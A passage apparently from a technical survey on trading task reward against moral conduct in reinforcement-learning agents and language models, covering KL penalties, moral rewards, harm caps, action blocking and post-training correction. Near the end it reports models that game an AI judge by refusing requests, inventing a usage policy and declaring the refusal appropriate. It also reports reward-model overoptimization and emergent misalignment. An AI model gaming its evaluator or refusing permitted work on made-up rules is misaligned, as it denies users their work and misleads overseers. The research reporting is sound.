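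The result depends heavily on whether training continues. If the experimenter freezes the policy and the officer cannot observe the chance of detection, conduct stays the same, so retention is 1 for both officers and doesn't measure character. A frozen policy is a useful test only if the officer can see the new incentives and was trained on a range of them.

A harsher version removes the penalty and goes on training with task reward alone. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analysed a simple learner in this position. It keeps a count, for each situation, of how often the environment rewarded the task and how often it rewarded good conduct, and acts in roughly those proportions. If an officer of this kind has lived through n_H days on which only refusal paid, followed by n days on which only acceptance pays, its probability of accepting is

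$$p = \frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}$$

when it starts with no preference. After 100 honest days it takes another 100 corrupt ones before the officer accepts half of all bribes. But the first bribe is more likely than not within 12 days. With 1,000 honest days, the figures are 1,000 and 37. The time to reversal grows in proportion to the honest training, whereas the time to the first violation grows only with its square root. With 100 copies of the officer at work, the first violation among them comes about ten times sooner.

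A learner that forgets does worse, because however long its honest training lasted, its recent rewards soon outweigh it. If its probability of accepting a bribe moves a tenth of the way each day toward whatever the environment just rewarded, it will accept half of the bribes it is offered within seven days once bribes are rewarded. Nobody has shown which of these learners an affinity agent resembles, so an experiment should record both the first violation and the point at which conduct reverses.

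Brennan and colleagues also suggest holding the moral stakes fixed while raising the value of the task. They prove that if a policy passes a fixed weighted sum of task value and moral cost through a logistic function, it violates more often as the task value rises. The officer's policy under a KL penalty has exactly this form for a one-off bribe, so a plot of its log-odds of accepting against the size of the bribe should be a straight line with slope 1/λ. A truly settled disposition would give a flat line. The experimenter can also use the plot to check training, because if the measured slope differs much from 1/λ, the agent has not reached the best policy.

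A model's average rate of cooperation and its sensitivity to payoffs can change separately. *Coopshift* (2026) measured both in language models playing five cooperation games. Between two stages of training, cooperation in one version of the games rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the drop in cooperation across the tested range of payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.75. The average rate alone would not have shown that cooperation had also become less sensitive to incentives.

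*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) supplies a protocol for the partner swap. It trains a population of agents together, then mixes its members with agents that none of them has met and measures their performance without further training. In *Fog of Love*, an experimenter could take one player from a pair with a cooperative prior and match it in turn with a player from a different training run, a player trained without a penalty, and a script that always picks the highest-reward option.

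The swap needs two scores, one for the player's own choices and one for the outcome. The cooperative players succeeded partly because both favoured the first option that raised satisfaction, and an unfamiliar partner may not follow that convention. Satisfaction could then collapse even if the player still chooses as considerately as before.

Scripted partners make the test easier to repeat. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) paired nine language models with opponents that always cooperated or always defected, in games about issues such as honest reporting and users' privacy. The share of moral actions ranged from 7.9% to 76.3% across models, and in some models it depended strongly on the opponent. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what virtue requires against a defector, because a player who stops cooperating after repeated betrayal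 may have become less generous or may be showing good sense.

Language-model studies give mixed evidence on whether cooperation carries over to new settings. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned a model to cooperate in one game, then placed copies in a different trading environment with instructions to exploit others. These copies completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for copies without the training. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents that spent ten rounds in highly cooperative groups were generally no more generous in a new setting than agents from ordinary groups. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which probably explains much of the difference. Affinity training also changes the policy, so the first result is the closer parallel, but neither study used a virtue prior.

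### Drawing the curve

Each penalty weight gives a point with a task reward and a moral score. One point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on one, and the trade-off curve consists of the points that no other point dominates. The following figures are invented, with both scores scaled from 0 to 1.

| λ | Task reward | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
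| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The policy at λ = 5 has a lower reward and a lower moral score than the one at λ = 1, so it is excluded. *Hypervolume* summarises the other three policies in a single number. It is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point, here (0, 0), to each policy's point, counting overlaps once. Adding the area in strips from the lowest moral score to the highest gives 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59.

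Hypervolume is convenient but easy to inflate. If a researcher trains one more agent, at λ = 20, and it scores 0.5 and 0.8, the hypervolume rises to 0.63 even though the method has not changed. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same number of weights and the same reference point for each. Singh and colleagues report that adding their per-episode method to the others raised hypervolume from 0.0249 to 0.0264 on one task. Adding points can never lower hypervolume, so a rise that small is not evidence that the method is better, and they do not treat it as such.

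In some games, the trade-off curve is uninformative because the reward and morality scores measure nearly the same thing. Backmann and colleagues scaled each payoff between the worst and best available against the opponent's move. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always earns the worst, so the payoff score is nearly the reverse of the morality score. The most cooperative model scored 76.3% on morality and 24.4% on payoff, and the least cooperative scored 7.9% and 91.5%. The bribe example has the same problem when bribes are the only income. In a good test, a better-trained agent can improve on both scores. This is possible in Craftax with a ban on killing harmless creatures, because an agent can grow plants for food instead.

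Random variation in training is another source of error. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 random seeds, which set the starting network and the sequence of random events. The half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the scores from three seeds happened to be close together, which made the interval narrower than it was with all 20. The team settled on using ten seeds.

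The standard confidence interval for n seeds is the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t comes from a statistical table. It extends about 2.5s either side of the mean with three seeds and 0.7s with ten. Singh and colleagues used three seeds, and estimated the reward lost under a budget of one violation at 2.90 ± 1.06 for one method and 2.72 ± 1.70 for another. With intervals this wide, a difference of a full point between the methods could go undetected.

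### A full experiment

No published study combines a virtue prior with all these measures. Singh and colleagues come closest, but their methods change the reward or add a constraint rather than use a prior over actions. An experiment on affinity penalties could use a border game in which document checking takes skill, the officer sees the size of each bribe and the chance of detection, and smugglers harm people after they enter. *Fog of Love* could be a second environment for the partner swap.

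The experimenter would first divide rewards by their typical size, then test a penalty weight of zero and nine weights on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 100. Each weight would be tested with both the KL penalty and the squared penalty, applied to each decision. The experimenter would compare the two penalties at equal task reward, because the same weight can be stricter under one than under the other.

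Three controls separate the effect of virtue from the effect of having a penalty at all:

- The prior acts alone, with no learning. Its task reward shows how much of the job the prior already contains.
- A uniform prior replaces the virtue prior. It encourages random behaviour and favours no action.
- A shuffled prior keeps the same probabilities but gives each situation the list that belongs to another. It is as opinionated as the virtue prior but has lost the connection between situation and action.

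The shuffle must stay fixed throughout training. If the program redrew it at every step so that each action was favoured equally often, the pressures would average out and the control would become a second uniform prior.

The penalty can also be compared with a baseline that needs no extra training. Before each episode, this baseline chooses at random, with a set probability, whether the unpenalised policy or the prior acts. Varying that probability gives every point on the straight line between the two policies' average results. A penalty whose curve falls below that line does worse than choosing between them at random.

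To test schedules, the experimenter would choose three final weights and, for each, compare a constant weight with one that falls to that value and one that rises to it, over the same number of steps. Two penalties, three priors and nine weights make 54 settings, and the unpenalised agent makes 55. The two changing schedules add 12 with the virtue prior, for a total of 67. With ten seeds each, that is 670 training runs per environment. Singh and colleagues made only 183 runs, of about three hours each on a powerful graphics processor, but a border game should train far faster than Craftax.

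| Expected effect | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity lowers final reward | Task reward falls steadily as λ rises from zero | Reward stays level up to weights that clearly improve the moral score |
| A virtue prior speeds up learning | It reaches the common target sooner than no penalty and both control priors | The uniform prior is just as fast |
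| It makes training safer | Fewer violations in training than with either control, at equal final reward | Violations fall only where the agent also earns less |
| The moral content matters | A higher independent moral score than the shuffled prior at equal task reward | The two curves coincide |
| The conduct lasts | After the flip, the penalised officer stays more honest than an unpenalised one that was equally honest before | Both become corrupt at the same rate once the penalty is off |
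| The schedule leaves a lasting trace | Final conduct differs at the same final weight, even after much longer training | The differences vanish as training continues |

In theory, reward should fall as λ increases if training works, so a rise would more likely mean that the agent at λ = 0 was badly trained than that virtue improved reward. Faster learning is the least certain result, because a virtue prior contains little information about the task. The prior could still speed up learning by steering the officer away from bribes that bring fines, in which case the advantage should disappear when the experimenter removes the fines.

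Overlapping intervals would not refute an effect, because a small difference can go undetected with ten seeds. Before the first run, the experimenter should decide how large a difference would matter, for instance five percentage points in bribes refused, and count a result against the effect only if the whole interval for the difference lies below that threshold.

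## Other ways to strike the balance: moral rewards, constraints and correction after training

An affinity penalty is one of several ways to set how much task reward an agent gives up for good conduct. A designer can also add a separate reward for moral behaviour, limit harm, or leave training unchanged and adjust the trained agent's choices. Each method has its own equivalent of λ. The differences matter most when bad behaviour brings a high task reward, because that reward can outweigh a penalty with a fixed λ.

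### Moral rewards with a calculated weight

A KL penalty is equivalent to a moral reward plus an entropy bonus, so it differs from an explicit moral reward mainly in what the designer writes down and how the designer chooses the weight. Maree and Omlin found λ by trying several values. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, instead calculate a weight just large enough to make ethical behaviour the agent's best option. Their method has six steps:

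1. Describe a moral value using norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige certain actions, and a score from −1 to 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is.
2. Turn the description into an ethical reward. The agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks and gains the score of any praiseworthy action. Blameworthy but permitted actions earn 0.
3. Keep the ethical reward separate from the task reward, and compute every policy that is best for some positive weighting of the two.
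4. Among these policies, find the one with the highest ethical value and the runner-up.
5. Calculate the weight at which the most ethical policy overtakes the runner-up, and choose a slightly larger one.
6. Train the agent with an ordinary algorithm on the task reward plus the weighted ethical reward.

In their example, which concerns civility, an agent walking to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or make a detour to put it in a bin. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every step before that. One norm prohibits hitting the pedestrian, and using the bin has a praise score of 1. Three policies are each best for some value of the weight.

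| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Norm-abiding | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The norm-abiding policy has a task value of 1.43 and an ethical value of 0.12, while the ethical policy has 0.59 and 0.24. At an ethical weight of 7 the two policies tie, since 1.43 + 7 × 0.12 and 0.59 + 7 × 0.24 both equal 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore use 7.1, which makes the ethical policy score higher. Like λ, this weight is the slope of a trade-off curve. By switching to the ethical policy, the agent gives up 0.84 of task value for 0.12 of ethical value, or 7 units for one.

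The discount factor of 0.7 strongly affects these numbers. A praise reward of 1 that is four steps away is worth only 0.7⁴, or 0.24, which matches the ethical policy's score. The norm-abiding policy scores half as much, so it presumably uses the bin about half the time, when throwing the rubbish aside would hit someone. Discounting also heavily penalises the detour, so ethical behaviour reduces the task value by 87% even though the agent still gets to work.

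Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for any finite task in which ethical behaviour is possible. Any larger weight also works, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. No KL penalty weight is sufficient in this sense, because an officer whose prior probability of accepting a bribe is 5% still accepts some bribes at every λ.

The smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. At 7.1, the ethical policy leads the norm-abiding one by only 0.012, while at 20 it leads by 1.56. The agent in the example learned the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 training episodes, but its world was tiny. A neural network with noisy value estimates could easily misrank two policies that are so close. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the smallest weight because it changes the original environment least, but a designer who cares more about reliability should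 choose a larger one.

The proof also requires at least one policy that breaks no norms and earns the most praise possible. Suppose a norm prohibits the officer from taking bribes, feeding the family earns praise of 1 per meal, and each bribe pays for two meals that the salary can't cover. Taking a bribe then earns −1 for breaking the norm and +2 for the meals, a total ethical reward of 1. No policy can both obey the norm and earn the most praise, and raising the ethical weight makes the officer more inclined to take bribes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explicitly exclude such dilemmas.

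Even when the condition holds, the calculated weight is large enough only for the rewards used to calculate it. An officer who loses 2 for each bribe refuses any bribe worth less than 2 and accepts any worth more. If the designer knows that no bribe exceeds 10, a weight slightly above 10 will prevent them all. If someone later offers 11, the officer will always accept it after retraining. The method therefore suits small tasks in which the designer knows all the rewards.

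An experiment by Al Nahian and colleagues shows how moral rewards can fail without such a calculation. In their game Clerk World, a post-office clerk earns points for stamping forms. Whenever the clerk helps a customer or colleague, one form stops earning points. Two versions of their agent multiplied the task reward by a score from the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, and both learned to help almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost points. The multiplication may also have contributed, because a helpful act that earns no task reward still earns nothing, however high its moral score.

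The same moral rewards worked where good conduct did not reduce the final score. In a game about stopping a bank robbery, violence was the shorter route, but persuasion led to the same score. Agents trained with moral rewards almost always chose persuasion, while the agent trained on task reward alone preferred violence. All reached the maximum score, as they did in a third game, about preparing for a sports match.

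Another version applied the classifier's judgement directly to the policy's action scores instead of to the reward. In Clerk World, this agent took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others, but earned only about 40% of the highest score observed. The formula is flawed because it multiplies the policy's score for an action by the classifier's score, and both can be negative. An action with a policy score of −2 and a classifier score of −1.5 gets +3, so the agent becomes more likely to take an action that scored badly on both.

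### A cap on harm

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The agent maximises task reward as long as its expected harm stays below a cap d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Here c_t is the harm done at step t. The designer sets the cap instead of λ, and a training program can enforce it with the multiplier rule described earlier. The designer has to decide only how many bribes are tolerable, not how many units of salary a bribe is worth. But someone has to define and detect the harms so that the program can count them.

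If training succeeds, a cap limits misconduct much better than a fixed λ as the reward for it grows. An officer limited to 10% of bribes accepts 10% whether each is worth 1 or 100. But when bribes differ in size, a cap on the average works like the quota described earlier, so the officer can fill it with the largest bribes. The designer can reduce this problem by counting larger bribes as more harmful.

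Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constrained methods, unlike theirs, cannot rank one objective above another. This is true when the designer sets a cap without knowing what is achievable. But a designer who has already found the highest possible ethical value can require the policy to reach it. In the civility example, requiring an ethical value of 0.24 leaves only the ethical policy.

A constraint can also lead the agent to a compromise that no weight would make the unique best choice. If the designer requires an ethical value of 0.18, the agent does best by tossing a coin before each journey to choose between the norm-abiding and the ethical policy, which gives an average task value of 1.01. At a weight of 7 this mixture scores the same as the two policies, and at any other weight one of them scores higher.

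### Blocking actions before the agent chooses

For acts that are never acceptable, the designer can set the cap to zero or remove the actions from the agent's options. The equivalent of λ is then the list of forbidden actions, or the threshold at which a classifier counts an action as forbidden. Blocking actions works from the start of training, whereas an agent with a penalty or a moral reward may have to take bribes before it learns to refuse them.

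In the proposal by Ghasemi and Crowley, the "Deontic Guard" mentioned earlier is the first of three stages:

1. The guard removes any action that would break a non-negotiable rule.
2. A "Context Router" examines the situation and selects either a virtue policy, which favours consistent character, or a utilitarian policy, which aims for the best outcome.
3. The selected policy chooses among the remaining actions, with a safe fallback available.

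In the border example, the guard would remove accepting bribes from the officer's available actions. The router might select the virtue policy for a conversation with a frightened traveller and the utilitarian policy for dividing inspectors between two queues. The virtue policy could be trained with an affinity penalty, so λ would affect how patient the officer is but could not lead it to take a bribe.

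Ghasemi and Crowley have proposed this concept but not tested it. The guard is the best understood part, since engineers already have formal tools for stating a rule precisely and blocking any action that would break it. But rules tend to fail in ambiguous situations, so the designer should limit the guard to a few clear cases.

Ghasemi and Crowley want the router to learn from interactions with other agents, and they expect it to preserve good dispositions if training teaches it to value reputation and consistency. But such a router still has something to gain or lose from its choice. If nobody else can observe a decision, reputation gives it no reason to choose the virtue policy, so the officer's character could again depend on the chance of being seen.

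Older experiments indicate how well a guard works when a classifier recognises the forbidden actions. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the moral content of 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Their agent estimates the value of each possible command and subtracts 10 if a classifier rates the command as immoral. This effectively bans such commands unless one is worth 10 more than the alternatives. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act, and repeated both methods with perfect labels in place of the classifier.

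| Moral guidance | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, smaller reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels, smaller reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels, ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Immorality is the total severity of the agent's immoral acts, each scored from 1 to 3. With perfect labels, the ban nearly eliminated it, while deducting 0.5 from the reward left about ten times as much. A larger deduction might have closed part of this gap, but choosing its size requires the kind of calculation that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues perform.

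With the classifier, the ban reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its own averages. Two of the 25 games account for about half of the reduction, and immorality rose in three others. The classifier received only the command, not the surrounding scene, so it could not distinguish taking one's own lamp from stealing somebody else's.

The small loss in completion is weak evidence that agents can act morally without giving up much progress, because none of these agents got far enough to face many hard choices. Human experts who finished the games had an average immorality of 14.12, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in their solutions were immoral. A ban on immoral actions could therefore reduce completion more for a much better player.

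Șerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, tested different moral weights on one of the games, a murder mystery. An agent with a very large moral weight finished training at 1.81% completion without doing anything immoral, compared with 1.34% for an agent with a moderate weight. An agent trained only on morality, without the game's reward, made no progress. The thesis reports one run per agent. Immoral acts in this game, such as destroying evidence, also usually hinder the player anyway.

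Sagar's *Patronus* later replaced the single moral score with five separately weighted scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across five of the games, the agent with equal weights completed 6.29%, compared with 6.55% for an unguided agent and 5.00% for one with the 2021 classifier. For each percentage point completed, the equal-weights agent scored 0.03 on a measure of vice, while the classifier agent scored 0.10, no better than the unguided agent's 0.09.

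The comparison favours the new method, because a language model produced the labels that both steered the agent and scored it. When Sagar checked 150 of these labels, 19% were entirely wrong. In one game, the language model labelled the game's safety warnings as acts of care, so an agent could be credited with virtue for trying to walk into danger. Separate weights let a reader see which values the designer ranked highest, much as a virtue prior does, but the agent's conduct still depends on the quality of the labels.

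### Correcting an agent after training

The penalty, moral rewards and caps all have to be in place during training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices while it plays. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. The researchers trained a separate agent on the reward of each of ten test games. They also trained classifiers on other games to recognise each kind of bad conduct. The corrected policy mixes the two:

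$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

P_RL is the trained agent's distribution over actions, and P_attribute gives more probability to actions that the classifier rates as harmless. Like λ, the share α sets the balance between task reward and moral conformity. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either kill him or take his supplies and leave him alive. If P_RL gives killing a probability of 0.9 and P_attribute gives it 0.1, then α = 0.5 produces a probability of 0.5.

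The table compares corrected agents with one trained using an "artificial conscience", a penalty on actions that a classifier rated as harmful. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that a random player's total is 100.

| Agent | Points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Corrected, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Corrected, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
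| Corrected, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

Once points are included, the totals don't support the paper's conclusion that correction outperforms shaping during training. At α = 0.2 the corrected agent committed as many violations as the agent with a conscience but earned 8.5 fewer points. The conscience preserved 93% of the original score, while correction at α = 0.5 preserved 53%. At α = 1 the corrected agent scored no better than a random player.

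Correction worked better when it targeted a particular kind of misconduct. At α = 0.5, an agent steered away from intending harm scored 75 on that measure, compared with 114 for the agent with a conscience. For deception, the scores were 79 and 98. The totals therefore understate the method's value to a designer who wants to reduce one specific vice.

The researchers also steered the reward-trained agents *toward* bad conduct, and the results help explain the lost points. At α = 0.2, an agent pushed toward violations earned 19.3 points, almost the same as one pushed away from them. It committed 108 violations, also far below the original 162. Most of the change in both totals must therefore come from the disruption that steering in either direction causes to the agent's play. A long game requires a sequence of compatible choices, and if the classifier's distribution determines one choice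 in five, the trained agent has an 11% chance of making ten consecutive choices itself. An agent trained with a conscience can plan around its restrictions, which probably explains why it keeps more of its score.

False alarms add to the disruption. In the extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the classifier for killing detected 94% of real cases, but its scores imply that only about one in nine of its warnings was correct. Results also varied greatly between games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

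Even under strong temptation, the mixture limits the probability of an immoral action, as control regularisation does. If the classifier's distribution gives accepting a bribe a probability of 5%, the corrected officer at α = 0.8 accepts at most 24% of bribes. A KL penalty rules out any action to which the prior gives zero probability, but the mixture cannot, because it still includes the trained agent's policy.

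The great advantage of correction is that anyone who runs the agent can change α without retraining it, but this is also a danger because the same formula can remove good conduct. When the researchers steered the agents with a conscience toward killing at α = 0.8, their score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for agents that never had one.

### Which method suits which need

The table compares the methods on the bribery example. Each method's settings stay fixed as the bribe grows, and each trained agent has fully adapted to the size of the bribe.

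| Method and setting | What the designer supplies | Guarantee if the method works as intended | Bribes of 1 accepted | Bribes of 10 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 1.34 | Prior with 5% acceptance | Limit on average divergence from the prior | 10% | 99% |
| Moral reward, loss of 2 per bribe | Norms and praise scores | Full compliance if the weight exceeds every temptation | 0% | 100% |
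| Cap of 10% | Count of harms | Average harm within the cap | 10% | 10% |
| Blocking | Way to recognise the act | No recognised violations | 0% | 0% |
| Correction, α = 0.8 | Trained agent and classifier | Maximum rate for the act | 24% | 24% |

The designer should block bribery outright rather than rely on the penalty, because accepting a bribe is easy to define and never acceptable. A cap is better for harms that the agent can't avoid entirely, such as wrongly turning away a few genuine travellers. A moral reward with a large enough weight provides the clearest guarantee when ethics must always come first and the task is small enough to calculate every policy. Correction after training suits an agent that is too expensive to retrain, or one whose users want different standards, as long as a large loss of reward is acceptable.

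The penalty is most useful for conduct without countable harm. An officer can be too brusque or too indulgent with travellers without committing a violation in any single conversation. A designer could write a prior that gives a patient explanation a probability of 70%, a brief answer 25% and a refusal to explain 5%. A cap would require the designer to define excessive brusqueness, and a moral reward would require a numerical value for each answer. Large temptations are also less of a concern here, because few people would offer an officer much money to be curt.

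The prior also avoids much of the labelling. Hendrycks and colleagues needed a team of skilled annotators for six months to label more than 400,000 lines of game code. Their labels were for evaluation, but a method that counts harms needs similar information during training. The officer's prior requires three numbers, which travellers can read and dispute. The designer chooses those numbers to describe the intended conduct, but the conduct travellers meet also depends on λ and the task reward, so the designer should publish the measured frequencies beside them.

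This advantage disappears when the available actions change from scene to scene, as in the text games. Nobody could write a probability for every command, and using a classifier to generate the prior would bring back the labelling and the errors. The border officer has only a few actions, and their meanings stay the same, so the designer can combine methods by blocking bribes, capping wrongful refusals and using an affinity penalty for manners.

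## Language models: the penalty that holds a model near a reference

Reinforcement learning on language models has often used the same objective as the border examples, with an earlier version of the model as the prior. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers and keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference*. They also train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The model then learns to maximise

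$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

Unlike a virtue prior, the reference is already competent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it encodes fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. An agent that copied it exactly would be a usable assistant, so staying near the reference preserves skill. It preserves virtue only if the developers trained the reference to be virtuous. If the reference flatters its users, the penalty will keep the new model close to that behaviour.

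The reference is also much harder to inspect than a hand-written prior, because finding out how often a language model would refuse a bribe requires sampling its answers in many situations.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and the best policy as the belief that results from combining them. A smaller λ gives the evidence more influence.

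### One decision among hundreds of tokens

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm in the KL divergence becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right]$$

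The program computes this for responses the model has just written, and the average over many responses is the divergence. The penalty usually applies to each token, while the reward arrives only at the end of the response.

Suppose a language model does the border officer's job and writes a 500-token report on each entrant, in which one token records whether it accepts the bribe. The reference accepts 5% of the time. After training, the model accepts 95% of the time and writes everything else as before. Its total divergence from the reference is 2.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 0.005 per token. A second model still accepts 5% of the time but changes its style slightly, which adds 0.01 nats at every token, or about 5 nats in total. By both the total and the per-token average, the model that usually accepts the bribe is closer to the reference than the one that changed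 only its style.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) proves a general version of this for models that alternate between writing a long attempt and deciding whether to stop. The penalty for changing how the model writes an attempt grows with the attempt's length, but the penalty for changing the decision does not, so the model's writing is restrained much more than its decisions.

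Some programs also divide the penalty by the number of tokens, as *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) does when training a model for work on catalytic materials. At λ = 0.1, the officer's corruption would incur a penalty of 0.27 if the program summed over tokens, but 0.0005 if it averaged. Two papers that report the same weight may therefore apply penalties that differ by a factor of several hundred.

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's outputs at only a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after training and found almost no divergence at most positions, often more than 80% of them and sometimes more than 98%, although performance differed significantly. *FIPO* (2026) likewise reports identical output distributions at over 98% of steps. The pattern also appears without a KL penalty, so the penalty does not cause it.

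*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training is similarly concentrated, mainly changing the first few tokens of a response, and that this may explain why it is often easy to undo. One of the paper's remedies limits how much later fine-tuning can change those tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues, working on arithmetic, instead relaxed the penalty where the reference was unsure. A designer would want a strict penalty on the tokens that settle a moral choice, but would first have to find them.

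A penalty may also do nothing because of a programming mistake. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines programs that compute the sum above and differentiate it directly. The reference's part doesn't depend on the trained model, so only the gradient of log π remains. That gradient always averages to zero over the model's own samples, because probabilities must add up to one. The program therefore reports the divergence correctly but never reduces it, whatever the value of λ. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that other faulty versions can make training unstable or cause it to collapse, while correct gradients produced better models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Readers therefore need to know how a program applied the penalty before they can draw conclusions from a published weight.

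### Reward and true quality

The reward model's score is only a *proxy* for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two diverge. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train and check smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on each proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

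The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

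With exact training, a larger λ never increases the task reward or the proxy score, but it can increase the gold score if it stops the model before the peak. A virtue prior has no such advantage when the task reward is accurate. For instance, the border officer's salary measures the officer's income exactly, so every departure from the most profitable policy reduces that income.

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. In later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, no fixed penalty weight matched reference resets for one model, which suggests that how a model moves away from the reference can matter as well as how far it moves.

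The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

How much divergence is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true qualities of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the expected gain in true quality is at most

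$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data increases the useful divergence by at most about 2.3 nats.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as the square root, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a model on the reward, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

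A model can learn to exploit even a gold score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a language model with about 120 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained on the scores of judges that reason before scoring received very high scores from the gold judge. They had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing test judged by a different language model, one small model beat a much stronger one in about 90% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they had not found that it improved performance. A test of virtue priors needs an independent moral score, which could be exploited in the same way if a language model acts as the moral judge.

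### A safe reference as a defence

*Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct to behave badly elsewhere. For example, a model that learns to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty toward the original model prevents this. The study is the closest published parallel to an affinity experiment with several weights, although most of the training used imitation of examples, not reward.

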